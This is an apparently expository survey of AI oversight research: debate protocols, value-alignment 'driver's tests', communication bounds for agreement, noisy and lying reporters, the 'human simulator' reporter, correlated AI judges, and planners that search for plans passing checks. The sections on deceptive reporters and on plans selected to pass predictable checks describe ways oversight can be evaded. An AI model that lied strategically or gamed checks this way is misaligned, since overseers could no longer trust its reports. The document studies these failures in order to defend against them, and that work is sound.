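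In the simplest version, the defender writes down every step of the argument, the attacker names a mistaken step, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for the debater to lie consistently. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer, but the judge also has to read the location of the alleged mistake, so the total reading grows with the logarithm of the argument's length. In the flood-defence debate, ten of the eleven bits give the step's number and one is a judgement.

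The guarantee applies only to arguments that humans could verify with extensive checking. It excludes conclusions that an AI reaches through reasoning nobody could write out in checkable steps. The defender must also write a great deal, because it has to justify every step before the attacker chooses one.

Human judgements also vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which the defender leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. The defender must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the attacker objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the share who agree with the defender's figure.

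The number of judgements in this version is proportional to $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the final verdict is to small changes in the judgements. If changing the chance of each answer by one percentage point changes the chance of the final verdict by at most three percentage points, $K$ is 3. For an argument with $T$ steps, this version needs fewer judgements than checking every step only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. The flood-defence plan doesn't meet this condition. If people become slightly less likely to call each step sound, the chance that they call all 1,024 sound falls up to 1,024 times as fast, so $K$ is about 1,024 and $K^2$ is about a million.

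A constant number of human judgements can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K = 1$ would require roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed point. A machine-checked version of the proof has different constants, and nobody would run the protocol literally. Still, the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that aims to keep the advantage of not writing everything out. The defender, called the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it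 reaches a point that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward only for correctly identifying an error in the estimates.

This takes away the benefit of hiding a flaw. Suppose one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false, so whichever one the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only $1/q$ and the prover gains very little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about $1/q^2$.

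The same rule can defeat an honest prover. Suppose the flood-defence plan is sound, but the estimator assigns a 100% chance to exactly one step being defective, with every step equally likely. It therefore gives each step a 99.9% chance of being sound, but gives the whole plan no chance. The estimator is completely wrong about the plan, yet the prover can't show an error of more than 0.1% in any single step.

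Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing the chance that each subclaim is true by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the chance that the conclusion is true by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the conclusion requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, so $\rho$ is 4. For a plan in which all 1,024 steps must be sound, $\rho$ is 1,024. The estimator can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good plans.

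The estimator's work grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$, apart from smaller factors, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, which makes it more useful for training than for one irreversible plan. The paper's original definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired the error, and the July 2026 version includes the corrected definition.

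When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair for plans like the flood defences, which are as unstable as a plan can be.

### How much further better rules could go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. The defender breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The attacker then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and wins at once if the conclusion is more sensitive than the rules allow. Otherwise the attacker picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the process repeats. With $d$ levels of subclaims, the attacker catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.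 This holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

For example, suppose each claim is decided by a majority of 99 subclaims, about two thirds of which are true, and the argument has six levels. The full argument then has about 940 billion final points. With $\rho = 4$, one debate has at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a false claim, so about 12,300 debates give a 95% chance. Each debate ends in one human judgement, so approving one plan takes about 12,300 judgements. That is a lot for one approval, but far fewer than checking every final point.

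Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. To be right at least 95% of the time, they need at least $0.9\rho^d$ queries in total, which is 922 for the flood-defence plan. Splitting the plan into halves, quarters and so on doesn't help, because ten levels with $\rho = 2$ also give $\rho^d = 1{,}024$.

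The bound counts the attacker's own checks as well as the overseer's reading. An AI that can predict human judgement well could go through 1,024 steps by itself and name the defective one, and the overseer would still need only eleven questions. The bound matters for arguments with so many parts that even the attacker can't check them all.

A similar limit applies without the attacker. Chen and colleagues design proofs in which a judge questions a single AI about a computation that depends on human judgements or a large database. If the result stays the same when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the judge needs to check a number of answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't help much with the flood-defence plan, because wrong answers about a single step,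 or about one answer in 2,048, would still be enough to change the verdict.

### Evidence from training and experiments

The debaters must also learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a learning problem in which the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. In some cases, debaters that cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters that oppose each other can't learn at all. For some problems that take $d$ mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. In ordinary online learning, by comparison, the learner's error rate can settle at the feedback's error rate.

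No published experiment seems to have tested whether the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the task's size, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. Existing experiments measure whether debate makes judges more accurate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker language models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The judge heard either from the answering model alone or from both that model and a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

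The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges did much less checking of their own after receiving a critique and relied on the objection itself as evidence. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. This fits the flood-defence debate, in which the attacker speaks once and the judge checks one step.

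Human judges may be better at using objections than weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. When the weaker models were judges, debate significantly improved their accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. An authority that gave the eleven questions to a cheap model would therefore first have to test whether that model checks the step the attacker names.

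## Testing the planner's values instead of each plan

Every method so far has to be repeated for each new plan. An authority that expects many plans from the same AI might prefer to test once whether the AI's values match the authority's, and then approve its plans without questioning each one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposes a "driver's test", a short set of questions that a person can give to any AI system. Under strong assumptions, two questions can be enough.

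### What counts as a match

Brown and colleagues describe values by a *reward function* $R$, which gives every state of the world a number. They judge an AI by its policy and measure the results with the human's reward function. Let $V_R^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ the total that the AI's policy $\pi'$ can expect. The AI is *ε-value aligned* if

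$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s ,$$

and exactly aligned if $\varepsilon = 0$. The totals give less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

Because the condition covers every state, a planner that does well in ordinary years but badly after an embankment failure isn't aligned. An aligned planner's reward function doesn't have to equal the human's. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. The tester wants the smallest set of questions that keeps the risk of passing a misaligned AI and the risk of failing an aligned one below chosen limits.

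### Homes and wetlands: a test with two questions

Suppose the coastal authority cares about only two features of a flood-defence scheme, the number of homes it protects and the number of wetlands it drains. The authority gives one point for every hundred homes and takes one point away for every wetland. It can choose among four schemes:

| Scheme | Homes protected | Wetlands drained | Value to the authority |
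|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 600 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 700 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 400 | 2 | 2 |

The planner also adds up points for the two features, but the authority doesn't know its weights, $w_1$ for every hundred homes protected and $w_2$ for every wetland drained. The authority asks, "Do you prefer B to A?" B protects 300 more homes and drains one more wetland, so a yes means $3w_1 + w_2 > 0$. A yes to "Do you prefer B to C?" means $-w_1 - 2w_2 > 0$.

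Every possible planner is a point on a graph with axes $w_1$ and $w_2$. Each question corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and the answer shows which side the planner is on. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is a *half-space*. Two yes answers leave a wedge of 45 degrees, an eighth of the graph. The wedge contains the planners for which draining a wetland cancels out protecting somewhere between 50 and 300 homes, and all of them would choose B.

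| Homes that one wetland is worth to the planner | Prefers B to A? | Prefers B to C? | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | No | C |
| 100 | Yes | Yes | B |
| 250 | Yes | Yes | B |
| 400 | No | Yes | A |

The authority doesn't need to ask about D, because adding the two inequalities gives $2w_1 - w_2 > 0$, which means the planner prefers B to D. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove such redundant questions.

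They also require strict inequalities. A planner whose weights are all zero rates every option equally, so B and D are both among its best choices. It can't pass because it doesn't rate B higher than A.

The authority can make the test more lenient. If it tolerates a loss worth 150 homes, it can accept a planner that chooses C, and it needs to ask only "Do you prefer B to A?" C differs from D in the same way as B differs from A, so a planner that says yes also prefers C to D and will never choose A or D.

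In a longer problem, the tester compares *trajectories*, complete sequences of states, by their discounted feature totals. Each pair of a best action and a worse action in a state gives one half-space, and the tester then removes the redundant ones. With two features, the remaining region is always a wedge, so two questions are enough. With three or more features, the region can have many sides, and an exact test may need many questions.

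If the planner can report numbers, the tester can question it more directly, by asking for all its weights at once or for the rewards it assigns to at most $k$ states, where $k$ is the number of features. However, these answers carry much more than one bit.

### Why checking takes fewer questions than learning

As with a plan's outcome, judging the planner's values can take far fewer questions than identifying them. Suppose an authority wants to know how many homes the planner thinks a wetland is worth. Bisection takes ten questions to find the answer to the nearest home in a range of 1,024, and about twenty in total to find it a thousand times more precisely. Checking that the answer lies between 50 and 300 takes two questions, but if the planner fails this check, the authority learns little about its actual values.

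*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) shows a similar gap between checking and learning in a group decision problem, where the aim is to find a lottery over $m$ options that all $n$ people would accept. Checking a proposed lottery takes one question per person. Learning which lotteries one person would accept, to a precision of $\varepsilon$, takes on the order of $m \log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. For ten options and a precision of one in a thousand, that is about 100 questions, ignoring constant factors.

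Brown and colleagues prove a stronger result for a tester who can design the environments in which the AI acts. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the best state scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In every other state, the AI can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the worst. The tester builds two environments, with

$$\alpha = R(s) - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2} \quad \text{in one and} \quad \alpha = R(s) + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2} \quad \text{in the other,}$$

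keeping $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An AI passes if it stays in every state of the first environment and gambles in every state of the second.

For example, suppose a town with one flooded street scores 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, a tenth of the highest possible total. The planner should refuse the gamble when the chance of the best outcome is 75% and accept it when the chance is 85%. If it does both, its own score for the flooded street, on the same scale, lies between 0.75 and 0.85. (This assumes that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes.)

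When every score is this close, the planner loses at most $\varepsilon$ in each of the infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards, whatever their actions and probabilities of moving between states. It can overvalue its chosen course by at most 0.05 per step and undervalue the best one by as much, and with discounting each error adds up to at most $\varepsilon/2$. If discount factors vary, the tester has to use the largest, which gives the narrowest margin.

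A method by Amin and Singh for learning an AI's reward function takes on the order of $\log |S| + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries for $|S|$ states. The method by Brown and colleagues takes two queries for any number of states, but each query asks for a complete policy, so with 1,024 states the tester would have to inspect 2,044 choices one by one. With a truthful reporter, the tester could instead ask two yes/no questions: "Would the planner stay in every state?" and "Would it gamble in every state?"

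Testers can rarely build any environment they like. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem of teaching a reward function when the teacher must choose from a given set of environments. The method first picks environments that reveal different constraints on the reward function, then a small set of questions or demonstrations within each. For instance, a tester can learn how a planner values wetlands only in an environment where some plan would drain one. Good performance in environments outside the set remains very hard to guarantee without further assumptions.

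### Gridworlds and simulated driving

Brown and colleagues tried preference questions in small grids. In one, a robot earns 50 points at the goal and loses one on each ordinary square and 50 on each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot whose reward depends on these three kinds of square. They check whether the robot prefers going to the goal over visiting more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares over crossing water.

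The experiments used 50 random environments for each combination of grid size and number of features, and 50 random reward functions to create misaligned robots. Asking for the weights caught every misaligned robot with one query. Preference questions also caught every one but took more queries.

They also tested robots that could only show which action they would take in a chosen state. One method used questions about the states along a few informative routes, and it was nearly perfect but sometimes passed a misaligned robot. Another used only the states behind the non-redundant half-spaces, which made the test shorter but passed more misaligned robots. A third covered every state where a wrong action would be much worse than the right one. Its tests grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complicated, because many of the questions were redundant.

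In a driving simulator, a synthetic human with the tester's values revealed them only by choosing between pairs of trajectories. A program collected 10, 25, 50 or 100 of these preferences, estimated the reward function and kept the questions that made a useful test. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences brought little further improvement.

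Brown and colleagues counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the true reward function on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The perfect score therefore means that the six questions predicted the result of a much longer test of the same kind. It doesn't establish how well the candidates would drive.

In a pilot study with the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of candidates chosen to be roughly half aligned. The researchers judged each candidate's alignment by watching one trajectory. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a candidate that drives reasonably once may drive badly in other situations.

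### What the tester takes for granted

The theory assumes a rational agent, which always takes an action that is best by its own reward function. This lets the tester infer behaviour from stated preferences, but it also assumes that the planner correctly predicts the effects of its actions. A planner with the right values can still misjudge the soil under an embankment, so the authority needs to ask whether the steps are sound unless it has other evidence of the planner's competence.

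The planner and the authority must also judge plans by the same features. Suppose the planner would close the harbour to save money, but none of the four schemes affects the harbour. The planner passes the test however little weight it gives the harbour, and its next plan may close the harbour for two summers. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that some robots can detect when their features don't explain what a person wants and ask for new ones. That detection would help here only if someone expressed a preference about the harbour in time.

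The planner must also answer honestly, since a planner that knows the authority's values could recite them without sharing them. The tester must be able to state its own values or reveal them through choices. The two-environment test requires a score for every state, and nobody could write down scores for $2^{1024}$ outcomes one by one.

Observing the planner's actions avoids relying on its statements but can't provide certainty. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment for an arbitrary policy, even with finitely many states and actions. The policy may choose at random, so a good action today doesn't rule out a bad one in the same state tomorrow. A planner that takes a bad action one time in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 observations. If the tester could read the probability of every action, checking each state once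 would be enough, but that takes as many checks as any other state-by-state audit.

Without such assumptions about the planner, general certification looks hopeless. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no procedure can certify the safe behaviour of every highly expressive system without errors or gaps and in a practical amount of time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gathers similar results, including proofs that checking even simple properties of some neural networks is NP-complete, but notes that these are worst-case results. A planner with a simple, known structure could still have a short test, and Brown and colleagues obtain their short tests by assuming such a structure.

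### When people and AI still have to agree

The authority may not have a single reward function to test against. Its officials may disagree about wetlands, or each may know something the others don't. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement in such cases.

There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1, and each agent starts with its own beliefs about which state holds. The agents exchange messages until, for every task, any two agents' expected values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1-\delta$. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

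$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The proof, which also appears in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds up $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits for every pair of agents and every task.

For four officials, one AI, 20 objectives and a precision of one in 1,024, the formula gives 5,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. If each of the 1,024 steps in the flood-defence plan had its own objective, the formula would give 256,000 bits.

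Nayebi also proves a larger bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message carries only limited evidence and the agents first work out a common set of starting beliefs. For these methods, the number of bits grows as $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, where $D$ is the number of states in the smallest task and $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. The bound therefore depends on the size of the outcome space, which is 1,024 states if the authority describes outcomes by ten yes/no features and $2^{1024}$ if it requires a separate mark for every step.

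Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a small set of objectives and concentrate oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. One candidate objective is *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Another way to keep $M$ small would be to learn from a sample of requirements. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) provides a framework for studying how many stand-in objectives a learner must see before it does well on the whole family they come from. The framework's guarantees depend on how the requirements the learner has seen relate to those it hasn't, so learning from requirements about embankments and pumps may not help with requirements about the harbour.

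### Why two questions and thousands of bits are compatible

Brown and colleagues count questions, whereas Nayebi counts every bit exchanged, including the bits needed to state the questions. To offer the planner a 75% gamble, the authority has to specify the 75%. Specifying a probability to a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and the two-environment test contains such a probability for almost every state, so its questions are long even though it requires few answers.

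A tester can also stop once the planner fails, but Nayebi's agents have to continue until they agree. The driver's test has one tester with settled values, while Nayebi's bound covers many agents with the beliefs and objectives that make agreement hardest. An authority may therefore need long discussions among officials about what a wetland is worth, followed by a short test for each planner. The driving experiment had a similar imbalance on a small scale, with 100 preferences collected to produce a test of six questions.

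The authority would also have to repeat the test. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) concludes that alignment at deployment doesn't last and needs regular monitoring. If the developer updated the planner every month for ten years, repeating a two-question test after each update would take 240 answers, fewer than one step-by-step check of the flood-defence plan. But if a new council valued wetlands differently, its officials would have to agree on new weights before writing the next test.

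## Extra questions for wrong answers and for plans chosen to pass

Most of the counts so far assume the answers are true. If some are wrong, the overseer needs more questions, and how many more depends on the kind of error. Occasional random mistakes may only double the number, but if the reporter makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question doesn't help. The number of questions also rises when a planner has gone through many plans and kept one that passes.

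### Answers that are wrong at random

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of all the others. It then carries at most

$$I(p) = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits, which is one bit minus the entropy of the error. At an error rate of 10%, this is about 0.53 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 cases takes ten bits, so the overseer needs about 19 questions where ten would do with a truthful reporter.

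Information theorists call $I(p)$ the *capacity* of a line that flips each transmitted bit with probability $p$. Capacity is the highest rate at which the line can carry information reliably. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains that the hidden case corresponds to the message, and each question to one use of the line.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Most bits per answer | Questions to identify one of 1,024 cases, about |
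|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A reporter that is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one that is wrong 10% of the time, if the overseer knows its error rate and reverses every answer it gives.

To get close to these figures, the overseer must not rule out a case because of a single answer. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) studies methods that give every case a weight and adjust it after each answer. Suppose one of the 1,024 steps is defective and the reporter says that it is among the first 512. The overseer multiplies the weights of those steps by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1. The first half now has 90% of the total weight, so the question that splits the weight evenly is "Is it among steps 1 to 284?" If the first answer was wrong,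 later answers will gradually shift the weight back to the second half.

Greater confidence takes more questions. For questions of the form "Does the fault come before step x?", Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that finding one of $n$ cases with error probability $\delta$ takes on average about

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

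questions. The first term is the cost of finding the case and the second the cost of confirming it. With 1,024 cases and a 10% error rate, the total is about 24 questions for 99% confidence and 35 for an error probability of one in a million. The formula leaves out smaller terms that may matter when there are only 1,024 cases. An older bound without that gap guarantees 99% confidence with an average of at most about 37.

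A simpler method is to ask each question five times and take the majority answer. This cuts the error on one question from 10% to about 0.9%, but ten questions then take 50 answers, and there is still an 8% chance that at least one majority is wrong. Gu and Xu describe a better method, which is to repeat each question only until one answer is far enough ahead. If the overseer stops when "yes" or "no" leads by three, it needs fewer than four answers per question on average, and the error on each question falls to 1 in 730.

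The same rule works for "Are all 1,024 steps sound?", so a whole-plan question remains cheap when errors are independent. Checking the steps one at a time is much more expensive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, show that deciding whether any of $n$ steps is defective, with a small error probability $\delta$, takes on average about

$$\frac{n \ln(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

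questions in the worst case. With a 10% error rate and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 2,700 for the flood-defence plan, and their proof rules out any method that averages fewer than 1,875. To see why, compare a sound plan with one whose only defect is in the step that the authority asks about least. Only the answers about that step can tell the two plans apart, so the authority can't afford to neglect any step.

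Their method first tests every step to moderate confidence and then rechecks only the suspicious ones. If the authority keeps asking about each step until one answer leads by three, the first round takes about 3,800 questions and wrongly flags one or two sound steps.

### A limited number of lies

Errors may also come from a reporter that chooses when to lie. If it can lie only a limited number of times, the problem becomes the *Rényi–Ulam game*, a version of Twenty Questions that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be false. The answer is 25, five more than when every answer is true.

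*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof. With $q$ questions, the lie can be in any one of the $q$ answers or in none, so each number can produce $q+1$ different sequences of answers. No two numbers may share a sequence, so $n$ numbers require $n(q+1) \leq 2^q$. For 1,024 cases, the smallest such $q$ is 14.

Fourteen questions are also enough. The overseer first runs an ordinary search with ten questions. One case then agrees with every answer, and ten others each disagree with exactly one. The overseer next asks whether the truth is the leading case or one of four particular others. If the reporter says no, at most eight cases remain. None of them allows for another lie, so the remaining answers must be truthful, and three more questions identify the true case. If the reporter says yes, the leading case and the four others remain,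 and three more questions are again enough to identify the true one.

Cicalese and Rossi (2017), in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, give the corresponding minimum for more lies:

| Lies allowed | Minimum questions for 1,024 cases | Asking each of ten questions often enough for a safe majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 50 |
| 3 | 21 | 70 |

For any fixed number of lies, the questioner can achieve the minimum number of questions for all but finitely many problem sizes that are powers of two, but may have to ask about arbitrary sets of cases. Cicalese and Rossi look for simpler questions and find that, against three lies, each question needs to name at most four unbroken runs of steps if the number of cases is large. An engineer could ask such questions, although they would sound odd.

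In *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018), the cases can have unequal probabilities $\mu(x)$. If the reporter may lie up to $k$ times, the best strategy needs on average about

$$H(\mu) + k\,H_2(\mu), \qquad H_2(\mu) = \sum_x \mu(x) \log_2 \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)},$$

questions, ignoring smaller terms. The first part is the ordinary entropy. The second arises because an overseer who knows the true case can look back and see which answers were lies, so the answers must also carry enough information to locate them. For 1,024 equally likely cases, $H_2$ is $\log_2 10$, so each lie costs about 3.3 extra questions.

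The strategy uses later answers to detect a lie. Suppose step 300 is defective, but the reporter says the fault comes after step 512. The overseer then asks whether it comes before step 769, before step 641, before step 577 and so on, and every truthful answer is yes. Such a long run of identical answers would be unlikely if the first answer were true, so the overseer returns to the first question, asks it $2k+1$ times and accepts the majority answer.

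These savings apply to locating a fault. To approve the flood-defence plan one step at a time when one answer may be a lie, the authority has to hear "sound" twice about every step, because an answer it heard only once could be the lie. That takes at least 2,048 questions.

An overseer also needs some reason to believe the limit on lies holds. Dagan and colleagues summarize results for limits set as a fraction of all the answers. An overseer who chooses questions adaptively can find the hidden case only if fewer than a third of the answers may be lies. An overseer with a fixed list of questions can tolerate up to a quarter. A reporter that set out to deceive might exceed either limit.

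### The human simulator

If a reporter's errors are independent, asking a question five times and taking the majority answer reduces a 10% error rate to 0.9%. But a reporter that misunderstands one question in ten may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case repeating the question leaves the error rate at 10%.

Christiano and colleagues describe an extreme case in their report on the SmartVault. They want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has inferred. It could instead be a *human simulator*, which uses only the camera footage, the planned actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If a robber has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

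More questions don't help with such a reporter. Let $Z$ be a hidden fact, such as whether a weld inside a floodgate is sound, and let $E$ be everything visible to a person, including the plan, the inspection reports and the predicted video. The first answer, $A_1$, depends only on the first question, on $E$ and perhaps on some randomness unrelated to the weld. The overseer chooses the second question using $E$ and $A_1$, so the second answer doesn't depend on $Z$ in any other way either. Continuing like this for $q$ questions gives

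$$P(A_1, \dots, A_q \mid Z, E) = P(A_1, \dots, A_q \mid E) ,$$

and therefore, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(Z \mid E, A_1, \dots, A_q) = P(Z \mid E) .$$

If 20% of gates with equally good paperwork have a bad weld, one of these gates still has a 20% chance of a bad weld after a thousand assurances that it is sound. Adaptive questioning, rewording and majority votes don't change this, because the argument covers every way of choosing questions and combining answers. Cross-checking doesn't help either if the simulated person has consistent beliefs.

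A human simulator can still be useful to an overseer who hasn't read all the evidence, since it could point out a warning on page 900 of the inspection reports. A perfect reasoner might infer the bad weld from the plan itself, but the simulator makes only the inferences a person would make.

Training on human answers can easily produce a human simulator, because it does as well as the direct translator on every question that people answer correctly. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits their labels better. Suppose people label 10,000 answers and get 50 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while the human simulator makes the same mistakes and disagrees with none.

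### Judges that make the same mistakes

The errors of existing AI judges are correlated, but not perfectly. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If a wrong answer fools more than half of the available judges, consulting more of them at random makes the majority more likely to accept it.

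Majority voting can therefore lower the share of correct answers among those accepted. Going from one judge to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct ones only from 93.1% to 95.5%. Iyengar proves that, given many candidate answers to the same problem, extra votes lower this share exactly when they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, although the average effect was close to zero.

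The result was different for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With nine votes, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. When the system chose among 64 candidate answers, its success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. An overseer can find out which pattern applies only by testing the judges on cases whose answers it knows.

### When a planner searches for a plan that passes

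Suppose a planner goes through $M$ unsound plans and each has a probability of one half of passing any given check, independently of the other checks. A plan then passes $q$ checks with probability $2^{-q}$, so on average $M/2^q$ unsound plans get through. With a million plans and ten checks, that is about 977. To bring the expected number down to $\eta$ or less, the overseer needs $M/2^q \leq \eta$, which means

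$$q \geq \log_2 \frac{M}{\eta} = \log_2 M + \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta} .$$

For a million plans and $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives 26.6, so the overseer needs 27 checks. The expected number of unsound plans that pass is then below 0.01. The probability that at least one passes can't be greater than this expected number, so it is below 1%.

About twenty of the 27 checks compensate for the size of the search, and the other seven provide the 99% confidence. Doubling the search adds only one check, so 1,031 independent checks would be enough even if the planner went through $2^{1024}$ unsound plans. The overseer needs many more checks if each one is weaker. If an unsound plan passes each check with probability $s$, the number needed is $\ln(M/\eta)/\ln(1/s)$, which is 175 for a million plans when $s$ is 90%.

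A planner like the SmartVault's AI presents only the plan its search selects, so the overseer may never see the rejected ones. A useful short-answer question is therefore "How many plans did you consider before this one?"

The number of questions needed also depends on when the overseer chooses them. Suppose it has a large pool of questions and every unsound plan would fail half of them. If it draws questions at random after the planner has committed to a plan, the search can't have selected the plan for passing those questions, so seven give 99% confidence, however many plans the planner considered. The other 20 of the 27 questions are necessary only if the search could filter plans by the same checks. If the planner can predict the checks and look directly for a plan that passes them, even 27 may be too few, because the rule assumes that each unsound plan passes or fails by chance.

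Dependence between checks has a similar effect. If one unsound plan in a thousand has a flaw that none of the questions would reveal, about 1,000 out of a million unsound plans will pass however many questions the overseer asks. If the reporter is a human simulator, this group includes every unsound plan that looks sound to people.

### Evidence from repeated sampling

Programmers who use language models already select outputs this way, generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Iyengar calculates how often the selected output is correct. Suppose 10% of a planner's candidates are sound, and a check accepts 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 95 sound and 180 unsound plans. Only 35% of the accepted plans are sound, and generating more candidates doesn't improve that percentage. Requiring plans to pass four independent checks of the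 same quality would raise it to 98%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in practice. They used HumanEval, a collection of programming tasks with simple tests, and checked the programs that passed against a much more thorough set of tests. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

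They also awarded one point for each correct program and subtracted zero to eight points for each wrong program that passed. Even when attempts cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was more than one point, the best number for some weak models was zero. A coastal authority would presumably set a very high penalty for approving a defective plan, so it should be wary of a planner that keeps trying until something passes.

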